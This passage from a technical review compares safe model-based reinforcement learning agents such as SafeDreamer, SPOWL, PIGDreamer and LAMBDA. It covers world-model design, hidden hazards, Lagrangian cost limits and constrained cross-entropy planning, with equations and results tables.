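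A good loss for the cost predictor can't help if the latent state doesn't encode the hazard. In PointGoal2, which has many obstacles, Huang and colleagues varied the size of the code $z_t$ and found that larger codes reduced cost more. A larger code can hold more of the image, so this result is consistent with smaller codes leaving out details that mattered for safety.

### Does the model need to reconstruct the image?

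In SafeDreamer's most informative ablation (an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system), Huang and colleagues trained the agent on PointGoal1 without the image decoder's term in the loss. The agent's reward improved more slowly than with the term, and its cost did not fall.

Their explanation is that a model that reconstructs images more precisely also predicts cost more accurately. The image term trains the encoder to represent a hazard whenever one is in view, including on the many steps when the robot is far from it. Without that term, the encoder learns about hazards mostly from the few steps that incur cost.

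This matters for LeCun's proposal because the world models he favours do not reconstruct images. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers much like a latent state. A predictor predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action. Training compares this prediction with the embedding of the next observation, not with the image itself. LeCun argues that this lets the encoder leave out details that are irrelevant or impossible to predict.

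The known danger is collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding, making prediction perfectly accurate but useless. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, prevents this with two loss terms. One penalizes errors in predicting the next embedding, and the other pushes the embeddings to spread out in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The model learns directly from camera images and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Neither loss term involves reward or cost, so nothing in training makes the encoder prioritize hazards over anything else in the image. A guardrail function that takes the embedding as input would work only if the embedding happened to encode the hazard.

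SafeDreamer's ablation suggests that leaving out the observation decoder could go wrong. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) offers evidence to the contrary with SPOWL, a safe agent that has no such decoder.

SPOWL's encoder computes a latent state $z_t$ from the robot's readings, and its world model predicts the next latent state, the reward and the cost. The model also includes critics for reward and cost. Leaving out the weighting of later steps and the averaging over several copies of some networks, its loss is

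$$\big\|\hat{z}_{t+1} - \mathrm{sg}(z_{t+1})\big\|^2 + \mathrm{CE}(\hat{r}_t, r_t) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat{c}_t, c_t) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat{Q}_t, Q_t) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat{Q}^c_t, Q^c_t).$$

The first term is the error in predicting the next latent state, as in a JEPA. CE is cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, and $Q$ and $Q^c$ are the critics' estimates of future reward and cost. The critics don't contribute to the world model's loss in SafeDreamer, but in SPOWL they help train the encoder, which encourages it to represent hazards some time before the robot reaches them.

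To choose an action, SPOWL compares a trained safe policy with a planner that looks three steps ahead. The planner searches for action sequences whose predicted reward and cost are both at least as good as the average for the policy's suggestions. SPOWL takes the planned action if the critics' reward and cost estimates for it are no worse than those for the policy's action, and otherwise follows the policy. In the tasks where Latyshev and colleagues measured this, more than 60% of the actions came from the planner.

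They compared SPOWL after 5 million training steps with SafeDreamer and with TD-MPC2, the agent from which they adapted its world model and which ignores cost. These are the average rewards and costs per episode:

| Task | SPOWL reward | SPOWL cost | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost | TD-MPC2 reward | TD-MPC2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 27.5 | 52.3 |
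| PointGoal2 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0 | 27.4 | 179.0 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 20.8 | 34.2 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 33.4 | 103.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0 | 34.8 | 51.2 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 27.9 | 72.6 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 61.0 | 70.9 |

SPOWL's cost was at least 94% lower than TD-MPC2's in every task. It kept about 98% of TD-MPC2's reward in PointGoal1 and about 90% in CarGoal1, but less than a third in PointButton1. SafeDreamer's zero costs in Doggo and Ant are weak evidence of safety, because it failed to learn those tasks at all.

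Latyshev and colleagues also ran the reverse of SafeDreamer's ablation by adding a decoder to SPOWL. At three different weights, the decoder made the agent no safer and clearly lowered its reward. They think the extra term interfered with learning the critics.

The two ablations don't contradict each other, because the agents had different inputs. SPOWL has never used images. Its inputs include simulated lidar, which reports the directions and distances of nearby hazards, so its encoder only has to keep information that is already explicit. An encoder that starts from pixels must first learn to recognize hazards as objects. SPOWL shows that a world model can support low cost without reconstructing its observations, but not whether this holds for camera images. The only evidence on images from these ablations is SafeDreamer's failure in one task.

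Even that failure is weak evidence against JEPAs, because Huang and colleagues removed the image term without replacing it, whereas a JEPA has a term designed to keep its embeddings informative. A fair test would be to train a JEPA and a reconstructing model on the same images and cost, then compare how much cost the resulting agents incur.

Recent work comes closer to JEPAs that act safely from images. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) builds on LeWorldModel and adds a controller that uses camera images to keep one joint of a simulated robot arm within an angle limit. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) keeps a JEPA's world model fixed and trains two more models for safety, because latent predictions don't directly establish whether a robot will satisfy a physical constraint. One turns simulated embeddings into the robot's predicted motion, and the other extracts the shapes of unsafe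 areas from the current image. The robots succeeded in 82% to 99% of trials, depending on the test, with no observed violations, so a JEPA can be part of a safe system that uses a camera. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) also uses a JEPA for safe planning, but like SPOWL it starts from state readings.

Reconstruction also makes it possible to calculate the cost without the learned cost predictor. Huang and colleagues did this in SafeDreamer's tasks with numerical readings instead of images. They reconstructed the readings from the predicted latent state and calculated the cost from those, which let them set the cost limit to zero. This is close to a guardrail cost in LeCun's sense, a fixed function applied to predicted states. It was possible because the decoder produced quantities with a known meaning, such as the distance to a hazard.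 The numbers in a JEPA's embedding have no such meaning until someone trains another model to interpret them.

### What the sensors don't show

An encoder can only keep what the sensors detect, though the history sometimes makes up for missing information. LAMBDA learned to make the four-legged Doggo robot walk without readings of its joint angles, and in other tasks it learned to turn on the spot until the goal came into view.

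PointPush1 was harder because the box blocks the robot's view of the goal while the robot pushes it. LAMBDA earned an average reward of 0.3, about a fifth of what PPO earned. A version of LAMBDA with no safety constraint also failed, so the constraint was not the cause. As and colleagues then made the box partly see-through and changed nothing else, and LAMBDA learned to do the task safely. They point out that the earlier agents had an unfair advantage because Safety Gym's simulated lidar sees through objects.

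The box hid the goal, so LAMBDA earned less reward. It still met its cost limit of 25, with an average cost of 21.4. If the box had hidden hazards instead, the same problem could have raised the cost.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used a real robot arm to study hidden dangers. They distinguish two problems. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the situation is unsafe now. In a prediction gap, a failure is obvious once it happens, but earlier observations don't show that it is coming.

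In the test of the estimation gap, the robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary camera shows little of the temperature, while an infrared camera measures it. The researchers trained two world models of the type SafeDreamer uses, one on ordinary images and the other on both ordinary and infrared images. In each model they trained a safety filter, which takes over from the robot's normal controller when it predicts a failure. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both cameras, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone.

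To test the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera clearly shows a spill, but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made that mistake once.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy propose a diagnostic for each gap. The first estimates how much of the uncertainty about safety an observation removes. If $Y$ is the safe or unsafe label and $X$ the observation, they estimate

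$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(Y \mid X)$ is what remains after the observation. To do this they train a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output, which gives a lower bound. For the wax, the ordinary image scored 0.22 and the infrared image 0.80. The same classifier was right 87% of the time with the ordinary image, which sounds respectable, but its accuracy was only 63% when safe and unsafe cases counted equally. This is the imbalance problem again, and a reason to distrust plain accuracy as a measure of a cost predictor.

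The second diagnostic checks whether the world model, given three steps of history, predicts the right safety outcome when it simulates 16 steps of known actions. The camera-only wax model wrongly predicted danger in 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. In one example, the camera-only model predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax, which may help explain why its filter left the pan where it was. For the rice, the two models scored almost the same, 0.988 and 0.991 out of 1, even though one of them had failed to predict most spills when run on the robot. A good average over recorded trajectories can therefore hide errors in the situations that matter.

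The researchers also built a simulated vehicle that heats up inside a hot zone. The damage shows on camera only after the vehicle leaves. The safety policy that used only camera images learned to stop inside the zone, so the vehicle never looked burnt even though it kept overheating. When the policy also had infrared images, it drove straight out.

### Extra information during training

One remedy is to train with better sensors than the robot will have later. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy trained a third wax model that receives only ordinary images but must reconstruct the infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model still couldn't estimate the temperature well, so the filter lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures. The ordinary image contained no more information than before, but the model had learned that lifting the pan cools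 the wax. This result adds to SafeDreamer's ablation by suggesting that what a model has to reconstruct can matter as much as whether it reconstructs anything.

For the rice, they changed the filter instead of the model. They used the 50 recorded spills to find a risk threshold that should let through about 12% of spills, and the filter blocked any movement with a predicted risk above it. The camera-only model was so overconfident that its threshold had to be 2%, compared with 24% for the model with touch. Both filters then let the full bottle spill in 14% of trials. With an empty bottle, the camera-only filter allowed 18% of harmless pours, while the filter with touch allowed 60%. Calibration made the camera-only model about as safe as the model with touch, but only by blocking most harmless pours.

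Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, apply extra training information to an agent much like SafeDreamer. In a simulator, the exact positions of the hazards and the goal are available for free, as are the robot's speed and orientation. PIGDreamer uses this privileged information in three places:

- It trains two world models side by side, one on camera images and one on the privileged information. An additional loss term pulls the latent state computed from images towards one computed from both sources.
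- The reward and cost predictors receive the privileged information.
- So do the critics, which means that they can judge the policy's actions knowing where the hazards are.

The policy only ever receives the latent state computed from images. After training, the robot keeps only the policy and the image-based world model.

The loss term that aligns the latent states mattered most. Without it, the agent did only slightly better than one with no privileged information. Better critics and a better cost predictor were of limited use to a policy whose own latent state had not improved. Training a fully informed policy and having an image-based one copy it also worked badly, because the copy was imitating decisions based on things it couldn't see. Its average cost over five Safety-Gymnasium tasks was 6.9, compared with 1.3 for PIGDreamer.

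PIGDreamer's safety remains unclear. The costs behind that average of 1.3 are all close to or below its limit of 2. But in a second comparison in the same paper, its costs are clearly over the limit, at 4.2 in CarGoal1, 6.8 in RacecarGoal1 and 12.5 in PointButton1. In three tasks from the GUARD benchmark, with Ant and humanoid robots, the privileged information raised the average reward from SafeDreamer's 4.5 to 10.7 but left the cost about the same, at 4.6 against 4.2. Training took 28% longer.

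Huang, Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that agents without privileged information underestimate future cost. The proof is less relevant than it sounds because it treats cost like reward, assuming that the agent picks the actions that maximise it, whereas a safe agent does the opposite.

In PointButton1, PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer. The researchers then gave the agent direct access to the privileged information, but it still didn't improve. They say this is because the information they had chosen included nothing useful about the task's moving obstacles.

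## Training a policy under the limit: LAMBDA

LAMBDA, short for Lagrangian model-based agent, trains its policy on sequences that its world model simulates. This reduces the real experience it needs but takes more computation. It learns from 12 million simulated steps for every real episode of 1,000 steps, according to As and colleagues. A million real steps would take the Point robot about half an hour of driving, but the accompanying training takes about 18 hours on one graphics card.

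### One round of training

LAMBDA first fills a store of experience by acting at random. It then repeats this cycle:

1. Draw 32 recorded sequences of 50 steps from the store, update the world model on them, and compute the latent state at each of the 1,600 steps.
2. Sample five versions of the world model, which differ in their parameters.
3. From each latent state, simulate 15 steps in each version, with the current policy choosing the actions.
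4. Estimate the reward and the cost in each version, and keep the highest estimate of each.
5. Update the reward critic, the cost critic, the policy and the Lagrange multiplier.
6. After 100 rounds of steps 1 to 5, run the policy for one real episode, add the record to the store and start again.

LAMBDA holds each action for two steps of the simulator, so a simulated sequence probably covers about 30 of an episode's 1,000 steps. The two critics estimate the rest from the latent state, giving later steps less weight. To train the cost critic $v_c$, LAMBDA works backwards from the end of each simulated sequence and computes a target for every step:

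$$V_t = c_t + \gamma_c\big[(1-\kappa)\,v_c(s_{t+1}) + \kappa V_{t+1}\big].$$

At the last step, the target is the critic's own estimate. $\kappa$ sets how much the target relies on simulated costs ($\kappa = 1$) or on the critic's existing estimates ($\kappa = 0$), and LAMBDA uses 0.95. The discount $\gamma_c$ is 0.995 for cost, compared with 0.99 for reward, so a cost loses half its weight when it is 138 actions ahead and a reward when it is 69 ahead. As and colleagues also tried replacing the policy with a short-horizon planner that had no critics, and the planner did considerably worse.

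LAMBDA's world model is differentiable, so LAMBDA can calculate how a small change in one action would change the rewards and costs predicted for later steps. It then traces that effect back to the policy's parameters to improve the policy. An agent without a model has to estimate the effect by trying actions out.

### From a limit to a price

What remains is to turn "maximise reward, but keep cost under the limit" into a single score that training can increase. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy, $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected cost, and $g(\pi) = J_c(\pi) - d$ for the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. The Lagrangian form of the problem is

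$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\big[J(\pi) - \lambda\, g(\pi)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a policy within the limit, $g$ is zero or negative, so $\lambda = 0$ gives the minimum and the score is just the reward. If the policy exceeds the limit, $g$ is positive, and a larger $\lambda$ always makes the score worse, so the minimum is minus infinity. The policy with the best score is therefore the one that solves the CMDP.

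In this exact form, no amount of reward can make up for exceeding the limit, because the score is then minus infinity. But training can't use this form. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (Nocedal and Wright, 2006) points out that such a function jumps from a finite to an infinite value at the edge of the permitted region, and gradient methods need a smooth function. The plain Lagrangian method avoids this by using a finite multiplier $\lambda_k$. It improves the policy with the multiplier fixed, then raises the multiplier if the cost is above the limit or lowers it if the cost is below.

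LAMBDA uses a variant called the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a term that discourages the multiplier from moving far from its previous value:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\Big[J(\pi) - \lambda\, g(\pi) + \frac{1}{2\mu_k}(\lambda - \lambda_k)^2\Big].$$

The positive number $\mu_k$ is the penalty parameter. (The LAMBDA paper prints $1/\mu_k$ where the textbook has $1/(2\mu_k)$, but the update rule it goes on to use is the textbook's.) For a given policy, the bracket is a quadratic in $\lambda$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $-g + (\lambda - \lambda_k)/\mu_k = 0$, and since the multiplier can't be negative, the new value is

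$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \mu_k\, g(\pi)\big).$$

Putting this value back into the bracket gives the score that the policy tries to increase:

$$\tilde J(\pi) = J(\pi) - \lambda_k\, g(\pi) - \frac{\mu_k}{2}\, g(\pi)^2 \qquad \text{if } \lambda_k + \mu_k\, g(\pi) \ge 0.$$

Otherwise the multiplier is zero, and the score is the reward plus a constant. Cost then has no influence on the policy at all.

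### The multiplier at work

Suppose the limit is 25, the penalty parameter is 0.01 and the multiplier starts at zero. If three successive policies have average episode costs of 45, 30 and 15, the multiplier changes like this:

| Average episode cost | Amount over the limit | Multiplier before | Change | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.20 | +0.05 | 0.25 |
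| 15 | −10 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.15 |

By the second update, the cost has fallen by a third but is still above the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising. By the third update, the cost is well below the limit and the multiplier falls, though not to zero.

The multiplier is the penalty, in units of reward, for each expected unsafe step. At a multiplier of 0.25, three expected unsafe steps subtract 0.75 units of reward. Like the weight in LeCun's sum, the penalty is finite at any given moment, so a large enough reward outweighs it and unsafe steps are never ruled out completely. Training doesn't aim to rule them out either. When the average cost is under the limit, the multiplier falls, and the agent becomes freer to take unsafe steps that increase its reward.

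With a limit of zero, the excess $g$ can't be negative, so the multiplier can only rise or stay where it is. It would still be finite at every point in training, but the small estimation errors that led Huang and colleagues to avoid a zero limit would keep pushing it up.

Another approach is to let the weight on cost grow without bound as the policy nears the limit. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) does this in CERL, a successor to LAMBDA. The weight is $\eta/(d - J_c)$, where $d$ is the limit, $J_c$ is the policy's cost and $\eta$ is a small positive number. If $\eta$ were 1 and the limit 25, the weight would be 0.1 at a cost of 15 and 10 at a cost of 24.9. This works only if the first policy is already under the limit, and it doesn't guard against individual unsafe steps, only against exceeding the limit.

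### A price that arrives late

The multiplier adds up past excesses, so it responds slowly. According to *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), the agent usually behaves unsafely while the multiplier is small, then becomes too cautious once it has grown large. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes constraint violations during training to this kind of oscillation and overshoot. Its fix, borrowed from control engineering, is to make the multiplier respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing, as well as to the accumulated total.

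The penalty term in the augmented Lagrangian has a similar purpose. The gradient of $\tilde J$ weights the cost gradient by $\lambda_k + \mu_k g$, which includes the current excess. In the first row of the table, this weight would immediately be 0.20 instead of 0. *CSPO* adds a comparable term, but only when the cost is above the limit, and scales it by how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) compares the plain and augmented methods in agents whose policy is a diffusion model. The augmented version oscillated less and brought the cost down to the limit much sooner.

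LAMBDA probably gets little of this benefit. In the textbook method, the policy improves for a while before the multiplier changes, so the penalty term matters in the meantime. LAMBDA updates the multiplier after every gradient step on the policy. Since $\lambda_k + \mu_k g$ is also the next value of the multiplier, the penalty term only applies each change in the multiplier one gradient step earlier.

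The changes to the multiplier are also tiny. As and colleagues start the penalty parameter at $5 \times 10^{-9}$ and the multiplier at $10^{-6}$. If the estimated cost were 20 above the limit, one update would raise the multiplier by $10^{-7}$, and the 100 updates between real episodes would raise it by $10^{-5}$. The agent therefore gives cost almost no weight at first, and the weight builds up over many episodes. Ji and colleagues write that, in Lagrangian methods generally, a high initial multiplier makes exploration safer but can interfere with the task, while a low one delays the search for safe policies.

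For new safety tasks, As and colleagues recommend tuning the initial multiplier and the penalty settings first. This qualifies the case for limits over fixed penalties, because a designer who sets a limit doesn't have to guess the right multiplier but still has to choose its initial value and how fast it changes.

LAMBDA's updates use an estimated cost, which averages the cost targets $V_t$ over the simulated steps, rather than the measured episode cost. If the world model underestimates cost, the multiplier can fall while the real cost is above the limit.

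### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

A policy trained in simulation tends to exploit the simulation's mistakes. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that the robot can cut the corner of a hazard without incurring cost. Cutting the corner saves time, so training will steer the policy towards the place where the model is wrong. To counter this, LAMBDA trains the policy on several plausible versions of the model at once.

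LAMBDA takes a Bayesian approach, using the data to infer a probability distribution over all possible sets of world-model parameters, called the posterior. Calculating the posterior exactly is infeasible for a large neural network, so LAMBDA approximates it with SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian). After the first 500 training steps, SWAG records the network's changing parameters every 200 steps and fits a Gaussian distribution to the records. Each draw from this distribution gives the parameters of a complete world model.

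SWAG needs less memory and computation than the more common approach of training several separate networks. It was designed for a fixed dataset, but LAMBDA's data change as the policy changes, so As and colleagues gave more weight to recently recorded parameters. They also raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles to spread the recorded parameters more widely.

With $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of plausible models, the problem becomes

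$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi, p) \le d.$$

The policy should earn as much as possible in the most favourable model while staying under the limit in the least favourable one. Searching the whole set is intractable, so LAMBDA draws five models and takes the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate among them. With invented numbers:

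| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 14 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| Cost | 18 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 24 | 31 |

The average cost estimate is 23, which meets the limit of 25, but training uses the highest, 31, so the multiplier goes up. The reward and cost estimates used in training can come from different models, as they do here, so the policy may be training for a combination that none of the five models predicts.

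Optimism about reward encourages exploration. If one model predicts a high reward for an unfamiliar route, the policy tries it, and the new data show whether that model was right. Pessimism about cost discourages the policy from going where any of the models predicts danger. As and colleagues conjecture that an agent needs both, since optimism alone easily leads to dangerous behaviour and pessimism alone can leave too much unexplored.

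In effect, pessimism adds a safety margin, which is 8 unsafe steps in this example. The margin is wide where the models disagree and shrinks as more data bring their predictions closer. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) object in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* that this leaves part of the permitted cost unused, and that a less pessimistic agent might earn more reward within the same limit. LAMBDA's final average costs ranged from 9 to 23 under a limit of 25, which suggests that it left more of the permitted cost unused in some tasks than in others.

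### If the truth is not among the models

The pessimistic estimate protects the agent only under an assumption that As and colleagues call crucial: the true dynamics $p^\star$ belong to the set of plausible models. If they do, then

$$J_c(\pi, p^\star) \;\le\; \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi, p) \;\le\; d,$$

and a policy that meets the limit in the worst plausible model also meets it in reality. If they don't, the first inequality can fail. The policy can then satisfy the limit in every model and still exceed it when the robot drives.

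For example, suppose part of the floor is slippery and the robot has never driven there. All five models have learned from dry floors, so they may all predict that the robot will stop short of a hazard. Their cost estimates are then all low, so the maximum is low too. Taking the maximum helps only when at least one model predicts the danger. LAMBDA's five models share the same architecture, data and, because of SWAG, training run, so they seem likely to share many mistakes.

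Even if the assumption holds, five draws may miss the worst case. If 10% of the posterior predicts a cost above the limit, all five draws miss it with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59%. LAMBDA draws new models at every update, which makes this less serious, but the maximum over five draws is still only an estimate of the maximum over the whole set.

The CERL paper (As et al.) acknowledges that the assumption is hard to verify in many real settings. It argues that planning for the worst sampled model still makes an agent more robust to errors, which is a weaker claim than a guarantee.

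Later work from the same group spells out what a guarantee would take. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, require a well-calibrated model, which predicts the next state and also gives an error margin $\beta\sigma$ for each prediction. With high probability, the true dynamics $f$ must stay within that margin of the prediction $\mu$ for every state and action:

$$|f(s,a) - \mu(s,a)| \le \beta\,\sigma(s,a).$$

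They also assume that the agent starts with at least one policy known to be safe. LAMBDA starts with random actions and has no such calibration guarantee.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) keeps both assumptions but doesn't use a multiplier. Before each real action, the agent adds the cost incurred so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the action and then following a cautious backup policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the backup policy takes over immediately. This is much closer to a veto than LAMBDA's multiplier is, but it also depends on the true dynamics being among the plausible models.

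### Two ablations

To test the cost term, As and colleagues removed it from the policy's objective, leaving an "unsafe LAMBDA" that maximized only the optimistic reward estimate. The world model and the reward critic worked as before. In PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1, the full agent earned about as much reward as the unsafe one and also met the cost limit. For PointGoal2, the paper's main text describes the two agents' rewards as similar, but an appendix caption lists PointGoal2 and DoggoGoal1 as the exceptions.

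This ablation isolates the effect of penalizing cost at all. It shows that the full agent's safety doesn't come only from a good world model, and that the limit reduced its reward only slightly in at least three tasks. It can't show how much the pessimism contributed, because removing the cost term removes both the multiplier and the pessimistic estimate.

The other ablation kept the multiplier and the five sampled models but averaged over the models instead of taking the highest estimates. The full agent found safer policies with higher reward, and it generally needed fewer steps to learn them. The averaging version failed to learn the PointButton1 task.

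Both versions of the agent had the same kind of uncertainty available but used it differently. The higher reward plausibly came from optimism and the lower cost from pessimism, but the experiment can't confirm either because the change removed both together. Some of the safety gain might also come from the extra margin alone. In that case, an averaging agent with a lower limit, say 17 instead of 25, would do about as well, but As and colleagues did not run that comparison.

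*ActSafe* comes closer to isolating the effect of pessimism. In two simple simulated control problems, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, As and colleagues compared the full agent with a version that planned with only the average model. The full agent incurred no cost during learning, while the version without pessimism was unsafe. The full agent also ended up with less reward, so there was a tradeoff between safety and reward on these problems, which LAMBDA's own ablation did not show.

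## Planning each action under the limit: SafeDreamer

After training, LAMBDA uses its world model only to compute the latent state from each new image, and its policy picks actions without simulating what follows. Two of SafeDreamer's three versions still simulate at every decision. They try hundreds of action sequences in the model, discard those with too much predicted cost, and act on the best remaining one. LeCun's guardrail planner would work much the same way.

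Huang and colleagues motivate this design with a test in PointGoal1. A planner that used the simulator as its model, and so made exact predictions, reached nearly zero cost with high reward. Two algorithms that learn without a model did worse. CPO's reward stayed low throughout, and PPO-Lagrangian lost reward as its cost fell. A real robot has no exact simulator of its surroundings, so SafeDreamer plans with a learned world model instead.

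### The constrained cross-entropy method

A plan for the Point robot has 15 actions with two controls each, or 30 numbers, so a planner can't try every combination. The cross-entropy method draws candidate plans from a Gaussian, scores them, keeps the best few (the elites), and refits the Gaussian's mean and spread to them. After several rounds, the samples cluster where the scores are high. The method needs no gradients, so it can handle a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard.

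Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added a cost limit. They chose not to add a penalty to the score, because reward and safety aren't symmetrical: a slightly suboptimal reward is usually acceptable, but exceeding a safety limit even slightly may have serious consequences. Their method picks the elites by one of two rules:

- If enough candidates meet the limit, the elites are those with the highest reward among them.
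- If too few do, the elites are the candidates with the lowest cost, whatever their reward.

The second rule lets the search start from a distribution in which no candidate meets the limit. In the experiments, the method found policies within the limit from both safe and unsafe starting points, while the gradient-based methods tested did not.

Wen and Topcu applied the two rules to whole sampled policies. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies them to action sequences simulated in a learned model, as does SafeDreamer. Wen and Topcu's convergence proof offers little reassurance about SafeDreamer's planner, because the proof covers long-run behavior and the planner stops after six rounds.

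### One decision

The simplest version of SafeDreamer is online safety-reward planning (OSRP). It makes each decision as follows:

1. Compute the current latent state from the latest image and the model's memory.
2. Draw 500 sequences of 15 actions from a Gaussian that has its own mean and spread for each action.
3. Simulate every sequence in the world model and predict the reward and cost at each step.
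4. Scale each sequence's predicted cost up to a whole episode, and count the sequence as safe if the result is below the cost limit.
5. If the number of safe sequences reaches a set minimum, rank the safe ones by predicted reward, including the reward critic's estimate of what follows the 15 steps. Otherwise, rank all the sequences by predicted cost, lowest first.
6. Refit the Gaussian to the top-ranked sequences.
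7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there have been six rounds.
8. Draw a sequence from the final Gaussian, carry out its first action and start again with the next image.

The robot holds each action for four simulator steps, so an episode of 1,000 steps takes 250 decisions. Each decision requires 500 × 15 × 6 = 45,000 simulated steps in the world model, or about 11 million per episode. LAMBDA simulates a similar number per episode, but only during training.

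SafeDreamer also trains a policy to earn reward without regard to cost. In tasks with numerical readings, this policy contributes 25 extra sequences to each round. In tasks with camera images, it contributes none and affects the planner only through the critics, which learn from trajectories the policy generates in simulation.

The planner does not test the sequence it finally draws. If half of the elites pass a hazard on the left and half on the right, the mean of the refitted Gaussian goes straight through the hazard. This does little harm in the first five rounds, because the next round tests new samples and discards the bad ones, but no test follows the sixth. The risk is probably small, since the samples have usually settled on one side by then and the robot carries out only one action before planning again.

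### When too few plans pass

The second half of step 5 is the fallback. In an early round, it moves the Gaussian towards safer sequences, so enough of them may pass in a later round for reward to count again. If too few pass even in the sixth round, the agent still draws a sequence and acts on it.

Suppose a gremlin is closing in on a robot with hazards on every other side, and even the lowest-cost action sequence has a predicted cost of 0.9, which is over the limit. The planner then favours sequences with a cost near 0.9. This is sensible, because standing still would lead to a collision. But it means the cost limit only changes what the planner optimises and never stops the agent from acting. The planner can't halt and call for help, and it responds in the same way whether every plan exceeds the limit slightly or by a lot.

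The fallback also relies on a single total cost. Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to brushing a vase and 1 to hitting a gremlin, so the planner treats the two as equally bad. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a planner, TierCEM, for cases where some constraints matter more than others. It filters candidate action sequences by one constraint at a time, starting with the most important. If none of the remaining candidates satisfies a constraint, TierCEM keeps those that violate it least. It also returns the best sequence from the last round, so it never acts on one it hasn't scored.

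They tested it on a simple navigation problem in which a forbidden area blocks the lane to the goal. To get there, the robot must leave the lane or cross the area. They ran each planner 20 times with avoiding the forbidden area as the more important constraint, and 20 times with staying in the lane as the more important one. TierCEM ranked reaching the goal above both constraints.

| Planner | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that broke the more important constraint |
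|---|---|---|
| TierCEM | 40 of 40 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, weights tuned for each ordering | 40 of 40 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 40 of 40 | 31 |
| Constrained cross-entropy | 0 of 40 | 0 |

The constrained cross-entropy planner broke neither constraint and never reached the goal. TierCEM also stalled when the researchers ranked progress towards the goal last. Stalling is the correct result if both constraints matter more than the task, but it only works for a robot that can stay safe by standing still. The researchers note that stalling didn't occur in a version of the problem where the robot has inertia.

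The tuned weighted sum did as well as TierCEM, which is mildly encouraging for LeCun's design. But the researchers had to swap the weights whenever the priorities changed, and they expect tuning to get harder with more constraints.

### A limit for 15 steps

The cost limit $d$ applies to an episode, but the planner simulates only a small part of one. Step 4 therefore assumes that the rest of the episode will be like the part it has simulated. Leaving out a slight discount on later steps, a sequence passes if

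$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\hat c_k < d,$$

where $\hat c_k$ is the predicted cost at step $k$, $H = 15$ is the planning horizon and $L$ is the length of the episode. With $L = 1{,}000$ and a limit of 2, the predicted cost over the 15 steps must be below $2 \times 15 / 1{,}000 = 0.03$.

The repeated actions complicate this. Since each simulated step stands for four steps of the simulator, 15 of them cover 60, and an episode contains only 250. Huang and colleagues don't specify which count $L$ refers to. These are the thresholds for the sum under each reading:

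| Cost limit per episode | $L$ = 1,000 | $L$ = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0.375 | 1.5 |

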